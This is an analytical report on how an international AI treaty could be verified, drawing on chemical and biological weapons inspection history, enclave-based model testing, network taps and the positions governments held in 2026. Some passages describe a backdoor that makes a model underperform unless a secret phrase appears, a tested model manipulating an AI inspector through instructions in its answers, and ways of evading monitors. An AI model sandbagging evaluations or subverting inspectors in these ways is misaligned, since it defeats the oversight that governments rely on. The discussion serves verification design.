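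### A procedure that nobody has used

No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none appears to have done so since, as of late November 2026. The OPCW has instead investigated chemical attacks in Syria and elsewhere through special missions, under other provisions and decisions of its members.

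Governments have had opportunities to use the procedure. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom took the milder step of formally asking Russia for clarification under Article IX. Russia replied within eight days, and France raised the matter again in May, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records.

Sudan is a clearer case. Middle Eastern security officials gave the Washington Post documents that point to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and two sites where the army made or tested them, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026). Sudan denies using chemical weapons. Experts the newspaper consulted found the material credible but said only access to the sites and witnesses could settle the question. Any OPCW member could request a challenge inspection,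 which would provide that access.

Their reluctance has several plausible explanations. The accuser has to disclose some of its intelligence and may face a retaliatory request to inspect its own sites. If the inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, they help to clear a guilty state. A government can avoid all of this by making its accusation at a press conference. The OPCW cannot act in its place because its staff may not start an investigation themselves, as the OPCW (2025) told its Executive Council that October.

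The inspectors might also struggle to arrive on time. By May 2025, 51 members had not named the airports or other entry points that a team should use, and 20 had given incomplete or no visa information. Lack of money is a newer problem, and it shows that a powerful state can weaken an inspectorate without refusing it entry. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues, and that the organisation would pause operational activities in December.

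The challenge inspection procedure has never been used, but it may still deter violations, since a state that hides weapons at an undeclared site risks an inspection there. Nobody can measure this effect, and managed access has never been tried against a hostile government in a challenge inspection. The OPCW has tested its methods only in exercises, such as one for 13 inspectors in Slovakia in May 2025. AI proposals that borrow the procedure therefore rely on a text that is well drafted but untested in a real challenge inspection.

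### The biological protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but relies on its members to report on themselves. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union, a member from the start, ran a secret weapons programme under this system until defectors exposed it.

In January 1995, members began negotiating a protocol that would create an inspectorate. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. States would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, and certain vaccine plants and other sites that worked with dangerous organisms. The inspectorate would choose some declared sites at random and send small teams with two weeks' notice, and the host government would decide how much they saw. A state could also request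 a short-notice investigation of a suspected facility, but a majority of the executive council would have to approve it, whereas a chemical challenge inspection proceeds unless a large majority objects.

On 25 July 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the text, even with amendments. He gave three main reasons.

He argued that the protocol would not expose violators. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, a violator could sterilise it before visitors arrived, and a weapons laboratory could be small enough to escape declaration. Visits that turned up nothing might create false confidence. Supporters such as Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, of the Federation of American Scientists, replied that the protocol did not have to expose every violation. Declarations and visits would make it riskier to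 hide weapons work inside a legitimate plant, and investigators could start with any inconsistencies between the two.

Iraq provides some evidence for the supporters' view. UN inspectors noticed that it had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria, than its hospitals could use. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons. But those inspectors had much wider powers than the protocol would have given its inspectors.

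The American government also worried about exposing its biodefence work, because a detailed account of a country's defences shows an attacker which diseases the country has not prepared for. Supporters answered that the declarations would be general and that hosts would control the visits. Six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. Officials described both projects as defensive. The report showed that the United States had real secrets to protect, but secret projects like these were also a reason other countries might want inspections.

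Mahley's other concern, and the one Wasil and colleagues single out, was the danger to company secrets. A drug company may spend years developing a strain of bacteria that produces a medicine efficiently, and a visitor could carry off living cells on a swab. Supporters pointed out that hosts could refuse sampling, that chemical companies were already inspected, and that practice visits in Britain and other countries had not exposed trade secrets. The practice visits are only moderately reassuring, because the visitors were not trying to steal anything.

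These objections conflict, because the negotiators had weakened the visits largely to protect biodefence and industry, often at American insistence, and the United States then rejected the protocol partly because the visits were weak. Rosenberg and other supporters of the protocol saw this as bad faith. The outcome also fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, in which the least inspection that would deter cheating is more than a state can tolerate. The two explanations are hard to separate. The Bush administration distrusted several other treaties at the time, but its predecessor had also struggled to get American agencies to agree on the protocol.

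The Convention still has no inspectors. When Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in 2022, it could only ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The accusation was widely disbelieved, but there were no inspectors who could have examined the laboratories and disproved it.

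### Who inspects in 33 treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it invited about 60 people to spend two days looking for lessons that apply to AI. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is one procedure for checking compliance, so a treaty may contain several.

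| Who inspects | Treaties between two states (61 mechanisms) | Treaties among more states (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A body that the treaty created | 5% for both kinds of body together | 26% |
| A body that already existed | | 21% |

The breakdown comes from *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, who worked on the same data. They also found that institutions carry out 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall, but 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges. These 9 make up 43% of the institutions' mechanisms, whereas challenges account for 5% of the mechanisms in which states inspect each other. They conclude that credibility matters most when one state suspects another.

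Andersson Sundén and colleagues likewise argue that a neutral staff is easier to coordinate than hundreds of mutual inspections, and that its findings are harder to dismiss as political. They found that institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. But all ten clauses that protect spy satellites and similar national surveillance from interference are in two-party treaties. They suggest including one in an AI treaty with many members.

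The database records what treaties permit, not what inspectors did or whether they caught anyone, so it counts the chemical challenge inspection as a mechanism although nobody has used it. The figures also do not show that an institution would suit an AI ban. If the most important agreement is between the United States and China, the historical norm is for the two sides to inspect each other.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, uses the same database to score treaties from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification, with the most weight on the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, scored 58.69. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82 despite the danger of germ weapons. Wan and colleagues attribute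 such exceptions to politics. The American-Soviet treaties scored well because both sides had similar arsenals and equal reason to demand access. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores.

### Inspections that no state has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI inspectorate with three layers. A global monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and any information operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit sites routinely, at a state's request or when the network detected something unusual. Finally, unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any government having to make an accusation.

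They want the automatic trigger because states rarely challenge a violator backed by a great power. It would go further than either of the organisations they used as models. The OPCW's staff must wait for a state to act. The nuclear test ban organisation, whose 337 monitoring facilities inspired the proposed network, can send inspectors only after a member requests an inspection and 30 of the 51 states on its council agree.

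False alarms could overwhelm such a system. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every day and one check in 1,000 wrongly signalled a violation, there would be about 365 unnecessary inspections a year. If each occupied ten people for two weeks, the inspectorate would need roughly 160 full-time inspectors for false alarms alone, while the OPCW has about 100 in total. The inspectorate could ask operators for an explanation first and visit only if the answer was unconvincing, or it could make the trigger less sensitive and miss more violations.

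Staff would be expensive too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

With the trigger, a small country would not have to accuse the United States or China, and any refusal would become a dispute with the inspectorate. But governments would still negotiate over the trigger's settings and have to decide how to respond to a refusal. Like other ways of monitoring chips, the trigger would also probably miss a finished model running on a few chips.

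### Closer to chemistry in training, to biology afterwards

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a violator needs | Tonnes of material for military use | A small culture that can multiply | Thousands of chips for training, a few to run the result |
| What inspectors look for | Listed chemicals and their residues | Organisms that may also have innocent uses | Scores on tests that experts may dispute |
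| How fast evidence can disappear | Slowly, because residues persist | Within hours or days | Within minutes |
| What a full sample could give away | A formula | A living strain that a rival can grow | The whole model |

Inspecting AI training resembles inspecting for chemical weapons, because thousands of chips, like tonnes of nerve gas, are hard to hide or move. A challenge inspection's 12 hours' notice and guarded exits would suit a search for the chips.

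Testing a finished model is more like inspecting a biology laboratory. In both cases, the forbidden item is small, easy to copy, valuable to its lawful owner, and usable for either defence or attack. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Because a capability limit applies to finished models, the biological treaty is the more relevant and more discouraging precedent.

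The chemical treaty also began under easier political conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, which were of little use to armies with nuclear weapons and gas masks. Neither the United States nor China regards advanced AI as obsolete. AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because few organisations can train a frontier model, while thousands of laboratories can grow bacteria.

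### Hiding a model while testing it

Managed access works at the army depot because the officers can separate the secret from the evidence. They can keep the secret radar under a sheet while the inspectors look for nerve gas, which would be the evidence. With an AI model, the same file is both the secret and the evidence. If the operator logs off the computers, as the chemical rules allow, the inspectors have nothing to test.

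Some of the measures would still protect a data centre's other secrets. Staff could cover screens, remove papers and keep inspectors away from unrelated projects. Random selection would help inspectors find a large hidden operation. If ten of a site's 200 racks of chips are doing forbidden work, inspectors who choose 20 racks at random have a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If a finished model runs on a single rack, their chance of picking it is 10%. Even these figures assume that the operator cannot move the work once the inspectors have chosen, and that the inspectors can tell what a rack is doing.

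The model itself is harder to protect, but protection may still be possible because inspectors need to know only whether the model exceeds a limit, not everything in the file. The nearest chemical equivalent is the rule that a sample analysis may show only whether a listed substance is present. The inspected state could keep the model on its own computers, let inspectors submit tasks, and let them take away only the finding of whether it exceeds the limit.

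As with any black-box test, a finding of compliance would then be less convincing than a finding of violation. Under the chemical rules, a state that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. For a state that withholds its weights, those means would have to include some way to bring out the model's full ability and proof of which model the inspectors were testing, because a few sample answers cannot identify a model the way a glimpse under a sheet can identify a radar.

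## Testing a model without handing it over

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with warheads. They can confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the weapon works. Weapons scientists therefore developed the information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it out of sight and shows the inspectors only whether the object passes. Cankaya describes two examples in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. CIVET runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough for both sides to inspect. TRIS uses custom electronics to perform a single operation on a compressed radiation reading.

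Both sides have to trust the device. The warhead's owner worries that it secretly stores the full measurement, while the inspectors worry that someone has rigged it to pass a fake warhead. According to Cankaya, after three decades of work, researchers have satisfied both sides only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a factory could sabotage a chip almost invisibly by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components.

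Testing an AI model requires far more complicated machines than reading a radiation spectrum does. Some designers want both sides to check those machines as thoroughly as possible, while others try to arrange the test so that neither side has to trust the other's equipment.

### One test from start to finish

Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre, which would in effect be an information barrier. Rival states would check the hardware together, and a neutral institution would run the site, preferably in a neutral country. The United States could use it, for example, to show China that a new American model solves fewer than half the tasks in a test of AI research.

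Engineers from both countries first compare the building, cables and computers with an agreed design. Cameras and other sensors then monitor the site for tampering, and nothing enters or leaves unless both countries agree. The chips are the weak point because a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to examine them all without destroying the chip. Engineers could destroy a few chips to inspect them, but they could not prove that the rest were identical.

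Before the test, the United States makes a cryptographic commitment to the model. A program turns the file of weights into a fingerprint, a short string that changes completely if even one weight changes. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights, so the United States can safely give it to China. If the United States later substituted a weaker model, the fingerprints would not match. The United States might still commit to a decoy. To prevent this, hardware that China has inspected generates the fingerprints inside the American data centre while the model is training or running. China can commit to its test questions in the same way.

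The weights and questions travel encrypted to the neutral site, where the computers decrypt them only inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the machine that even its operators cannot read. Neither country sends anything until it has received an attestation, a statement of exactly which code the enclave is running, signed by the chip with a built-in key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the key's authority comes from the chip's manufacturer, so an attestation is only as trustworthy as that company.

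Both countries read the testing code beforehand, except for the hidden questions. The code checks the weights and questions against their fingerprints, gives the model the tasks, marks the answers and compares the score with the limit. If the model solves 250 of 600 tasks, the only message that leaves the site is that it passed. The operators then erase the weights and questions. Harack and colleagues suggest that each country might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory without the other's agreement, in case someone attacks the building.

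The United States could even agree not to use the model until it had passed. The American data centre would lock the finished weights with two keys, one from each country, and China would hand over its key after the test, so the United States could not use the model before then. But China could withhold the key to a model that had cost a fortune to train. Harack and colleagues see this as useful pressure on the owner to resolve any doubts, though the owner might see it as blackmail.

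### What exists so far

Nobody has built a mutually verified data centre, but some of the components are on sale. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer enclaves and attestation as "confidential computing". Nvidia did not design the Hopper version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that such features need more research before governments could rely on them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers these features probably good enough for commercial models but is not confident that they would protect state secrets from the United States or China.

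In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Falcon, Wagh and colleagues describe a pilot that the nonprofit OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. Harack argues that the approach could be applied at scale today, but the partners tested GPT-2, an old public model, on part of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a secret at risk. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges this and reports a later test in which both sides had confidential material to protect. Google DeepMind has published its own account of the later pilots. NIST, the American standards agency, plans to use OpenMined's software in AI evaluations.

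These pilots show that the software works between partners who want it to work. They are much weaker evidence that an enclave would survive an attack by a hostile intelligence agency with access to the building.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Engineers might design and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to make new chips and operators would have to replace the old ones. Security is the greatest obstacle to the neutral site, because no civilian AI data centre is believed to be safe from a determined attack by a capable state.

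### Proof without a shared building

A zero-knowledge proof might remove the need for a neutral site. It shows mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the private data used. The United States could run its model at home and prove to China that the committed weights produced a particular answer.

The obstacle is the amount of computing. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text, each about a word or less). Cankaya estimates that a model a hundred times larger would take about ten times as long. Six hundred short questions would then take 56 days on one chip, or less than an hour and a half on 1,000 chips, which a government could easily afford. But an AI agent might use two million tokens on each task. If the computing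 time rises in proportion to the length of the text, a test of 600 such tasks would occupy 1,000 chips for almost two months.

The model's owner also performs the calculation, so it would normally see the test questions. China could wait to reveal them until the United States had committed to its model's weights, but it would then need new questions for the next model. Harack and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs impractical at scale for now and doubt that they can verify everything a treaty might require. But if the technique improved dramatically, it could replace much of their design.

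### Six layers of evidence

A passed test is of little use if the owner has a second, undeclared model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore aims to account for all large-scale AI computing as well as test what states declare. It proposes six largely independent sources of evidence.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
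| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and trusted computers rerun samples | States would probably need separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
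| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on suspected violations | Other states may be unable to check the evidence |

Layers are valuable because a cheat has to defeat all of them. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat could beat one system 20% of the time and another 5% of the time. If the systems are independent, the chance of beating both is 1%. But the three layers that rely on people may not be independent, because a government that can frighten its engineers out of reporting a violation can also make them lie in interviews.

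The human layers of verification, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, need little new technology, but experts disagree about how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective. Harack and colleagues think whistleblowing could work in open settings such as academic research, but not in militaries or secret government projects, where officials could choose loyal staff, threaten their families, or keep the forbidden work away from anyone who could report it.

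Some chip security features are already common, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all three technical layers until research advances substantially. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and add it to existing chips. They expected most other methods to take years to develop. Even the finished system would focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months.

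### Network taps and recomputation

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, doubts that the United States and China will ever trust the same complex chip. In Cankaya's 2026 working draft, each country relies only on its own computers, and the parts they share are simple enough to inspect, such as joined strands of glass fibre that split a light signal into identical copies.

Suppose the United States wants to check a Chinese data centre. American taps on the cables entering and leaving each group of AI chips turn all the traffic into fingerprints and send them to the United States. China receives an identical copy of what the taps send and recalculates the fingerprints from its own records to confirm that the taps are not sending anything else.

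Later, the United States chooses some fingerprints at random. China must send the matching records to three groups of computers in a sealed room in the same data centre. China trusts one group, the United States another, and a third party the last. Each group reruns the model on the recorded request and checks that the output matches and that the model is on an approved list. A verdict leaves the room only if all three groups agree.

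The heavy calculations need fast commercial chips, which might be compromised. The chips therefore have to produce their own output without seeing the one China recorded, and a much simpler computer compares the two. The chips must repeat the original calculation exactly, which is difficult because AI chips round differently depending on how they group the work. Cankaya has reproduced the results of one small model exactly, using software that imitates the original order of calculation.

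If 3,000 random checks find no violation, the United States can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of requests broke the rules. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips running a large model handle about 170 million requests a day, so up to 170,000 forbidden requests a day could go undetected. After 30 days of clean results, that maximum would fall to about 5,700 a day, assuming a steady rate of cheating. Even that many could matter if the forbidden model were good at AI research.

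Companies already use network taps to record traffic on stock exchanges, and laboratories have tested other parts of the design. Nobody has assembled the whole system or tested it against a hostile state. One missing part is a filter that would remove hidden signals from network traffic and be hard-wired so that nobody could reprogram it. Cankaya also leaves open how to securely install and power the sealed room's equipment. The draft's design goals, which are not forecasts, require a system that states could install in weeks or months, preferably for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

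### Matching the tested model to the one in use

The two designs work well together. A model that passed at the neutral site could go on the approved list, and the taps could check that the data centre ran nothing else. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes something similar for the public. An enclave would run the tests and publish a signed result, so users could later confirm they were using the tested model. *Beyond Training* finds that Google's and Amazon's AI services do not yet offer customers this kind of proof, although both companies sell enclaves for other computing.

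Even a minute of further training would completely change a model's exact fingerprint, so a company that updated its model every week would need 52 tests a year or an agreed exemption for small changes. An exemption would be risky because a small amount of training can bring out an ability that the first test missed.

The fingerprint also stays the same when an owner gives the model better tools, better instructions or more computing time per task, any of which might take it over the limit. Cankaya proposes that owners report the software around a model as well as its weights, so that inspectors could check that the approved combination was in use.

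A developer could defeat a check that the tested and deployed weights match by building a hidden password into the model. Harack and colleagues describe a model trained to do badly unless a request contains a secret phrase. The weights would be identical and every machine would work correctly, but the test would understate the model's capabilities. Inspectors might find traces of the trick in the training code. They could also use that code to train small models on known data, then estimate how capable the large one should be. But Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would find the deception without a great deal of time.

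### Secret questions that the owner can trust

Testers would keep their questions secret to stop the owner from preparing the model for them. The questions may also be dangerous, since a test of knowledge about biological weapons has to contain some of that knowledge. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of outside testing do too little to protect the testers' secrets.

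But secret questions could be a cover for spying. Harack and colleagues imagine a test of whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The answer could tell an enemy how to hide its vehicles. They suggest checking hidden tests against public ones, and that experts from neutral countries might read the questions. These safeguards would also need to be checked, and they do not claim to have solved the problem.

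A technique from cryptography called cut-and-choose would help the United States catch spying questions. China would commit to 1,200 questions, the United States would open 600 of them at random, and the model would answer the other 600. If China had planted ten spying questions, the United States would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. A single planted question would go undetected half the time, but it would reveal almost nothing if every question counted equally towards one verdict. But China would have to write twice as many questions and could not reuse the opened ones.

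### Work that needs human judgement

Good testers read a model's output, notice when something has gone wrong and try another approach. If the test ran inside an enclave, they would not see the output. If many runs ended without an answer, as in Epoch AI's experiment with GPT-6 Astra, the inspectors might receive a pass and never learn why. The testing code could report unfinished runs, but only if whoever wrote it had anticipated the problem. The owner would have to approve any improvement to the code before the next attempt.

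White-box testing is harder still, because interpreting a model's internal activity is a research problem with no fixed procedure. Harack and colleagues would allow human assessors into the neutral site when automated tests were not enough. The assessors would examine only what the owner had agreed to show them and send out a single yes or no for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag visible from outside.

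Assessors can still remember what they saw after operators wipe the computers' memory. Harack and colleagues suggest banning assessors from working for governments or major AI companies for some years afterwards. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations. Microsoft and Huawei set a milder precedent by letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. But people can read source code, whereas an assessor would need software tools to examine a terabyte of weights.

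Operators could erase an AI inspector after each job so that it keeps no memory of what it saw. Cankaya describes an inspector, based on Anthropic's Claude, that uses power consumption and similar data to judge whether chips are training a model or running one. Finding out whether a model is hiding an ability is much harder. The inspected model might also manipulate the inspector by putting instructions in its answers.

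### What the answers give away

A pass or fail is one bit, and the weights of a top model come to about eight trillion bits, so no realistic number of verdicts could be used to reconstruct the model. Verdicts can still reveal a good deal about the model, though. If China could repeat a test of 600 tasks with a different pass mark each time, ten answers would reveal the exact score. Separate verdicts on a hundred abilities would give China a profile of the model's strengths and weaknesses. A treaty would therefore have to fix the pass marks and limit the number of tests.

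A failed test can also leak information. A computer in Cankaya's sealed room could be rigged to give a wrong answer, so that the three groups disagreed and no verdict came out. The computer's owner would then learn one bit about the data it had processed. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such faults, with an investigation if a device exceeds it.

Hidden physical signals, such as radio waves or small changes in power use, are a greater danger. Cankaya thinks engineers could limit leaks through these signals from the whole data centre to below about 1,000 bits a second much more easily than they could eliminate them. At that rate, a spy would need about 250 years to extract a terabyte of weights, but less than half a minute for a page describing a new training method. The sealed room would need much stricter protection because the foreign computers inside it have direct access to secrets.

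### Who checks the checkers

With secure enclaves, both countries depend on a chip company. China would have to believe that Nvidia had not given the American government a copy of its keys, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring chips from the factory onwards, or running two systems that rely on different manufacturers. Either measure would make an attack harder, but a state could still practise in secret on copies of the equipment and attack only once it had a method that worked.

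Cankaya's three groups of computers avoid this dependence, but because all three must agree, the inspected state could block an unwelcome verdict by having its own computers report a different one. The mismatch alone wouldn't show whether the state had cheated or whether a software error or stray cosmic ray was responsible. Disagreement would trigger an investigation, but Cankaya leaves the rules for it to negotiators. Under MIRI's draft treaty, either country could veto the outcome.

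### The sovereignty costs that remain

These systems would do the most to protect weights and trade secrets. Inspectors could test a model without having a copy to lose, sell or carry home, which would remove much of the trade-off between proving compliance and exposing secrets. If the testing took place at a neutral site, the encrypted weights would still leave the country, and a thief could keep the file until someone found a way to break the encryption. Cankaya's design keeps the weights in the owner's building, but it still carries some risk because it lets a rival's computers work on them there.

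Foreign officials might spend more time inside national sites, because someone has to inspect the hardware, install the sensors and make sure nobody alters them. AI chips fail often, and Harack and colleagues expect that an inspector might have to watch each repair.

The technology also would not give a government back the final say over its own compliance. It would probably make a finding harder to dispute, because the owner would have approved the code and checked the equipment in advance. If the treaty used the two-key lock, a rival could also physically stop the owner from running its own model.

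For military computing, Harack and colleagues suggest putting AI chips in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal each container. The army could then move it anywhere without telling the inspectors its location, while sensors inside reported any tampering. But a rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out the container's position from when its sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would reduce this risk. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and are unsure whether armed forces would accept detailed records of their computing even if the location stayed secret.

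## Would states open their national-security models? Positions in 2026

Ways of testing a model without exposing it will help only if governments agree to submit their own models. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have offered foreign inspectors a model that its armed forces or intelligence agencies use. Many governments want outside testing, but mainly of models that companies release.

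### What the laws exempt

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. According to the Act's preamble, this is because the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and because international law is a better framework for military AI.

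The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an army lends its system to the police to use against ordinary crime, the Act covers that use. A company that sells one model to both banks and an air force must also comply. The European Commission could therefore test the commercial model, but probably not a version that the air force had trained further on classified files and did not share.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Each party sets up its own oversight, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.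 The convention also excludes most research on systems not yet in use, the stage at which a ban on superintelligence would matter most.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so they do not apply to a laboratory or an army that uses its model only internally.

A new treaty could override all these exemptions. But governments insisted on them even when the overseers would have been their own regulators, their allies or the EU. Accepting an inspectorate with staff from a rival power would be a much bigger concession.

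### Trump's objections

On 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected any international control of AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly, calling it a "globalist scheme". He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he promised to watch the technology through the Department of Justice.

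Trump's tone softened in November. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quotes him: "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

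Trump objects to outside control and to losing ground to China. A treaty that bound China equally might meet his concern about China. His objection to outside control would rule out an agency whose council could outvote the United States, as in the September 2025 version of MIRI's treaty. The November version gives the United States a veto, which would be easier to defend in Washington, but American companies would still have to admit Chinese inspectors.

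Some of those companies are more willing than their government. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech and called for common standards for testing models. Common standards would not determine who did the testing.

### China's support for UN oversight

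China's leaders speak more favourably of international rules. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi Jinping said during his September visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

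China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports discussing a UN institution for AI but does not offer inspection. It calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. Oversight through the UN would suit China's concern for sovereignty, because China could veto any penalty that came before the Security Council.

China accepts some foreign inspectors, including those who visit its declared chemical plants. But in the final negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it objected to letting a simple majority of the treaty's Executive Council order an on-site inspection. The treaty requires 30 of the council's 51 votes.

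Chinese developers are already used to government testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a mandatory system of model registration and testing that has not dramatically slowed innovation. China could therefore join a scheme that certified national regulators more easily than one that sent foreigners to test its models, but other states would then have to trust the Chinese regulator's results.

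### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the United States calls the technology "super intelligence" in its version.

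On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He warned against illusions about their differences. Exchanging methods would help prepare for the joint calibration that AI testers need, without requiring either country to hand over a model.

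EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements about the incident channel did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Because each government would be reporting on itself, the channel would help with accidents that both sides wanted to contain but do little about a secret project.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips that week. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

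This agreement is the closest the United States and China have come to a common rule on military AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither country has explained how it would work. The rule restricts how armies use models without limiting what the models can do, so testing a model would not show whether an officer had approved a strike. Inspectors would need records from command systems during real operations, which an army would probably guard at least as closely as its models. Even an officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would satisfy the rule as Bessent described it.

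Fujimoto and Benz work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they argue that it may be too early for arms control on military AI. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but no method of examining a model's internal workings yet gives evidence that all experts would accept. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. The dialogue and the incident channel are both measures of this kind.

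### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. AI should be used for purposes such as science and medicine and kept out of the hands of "bad actors".

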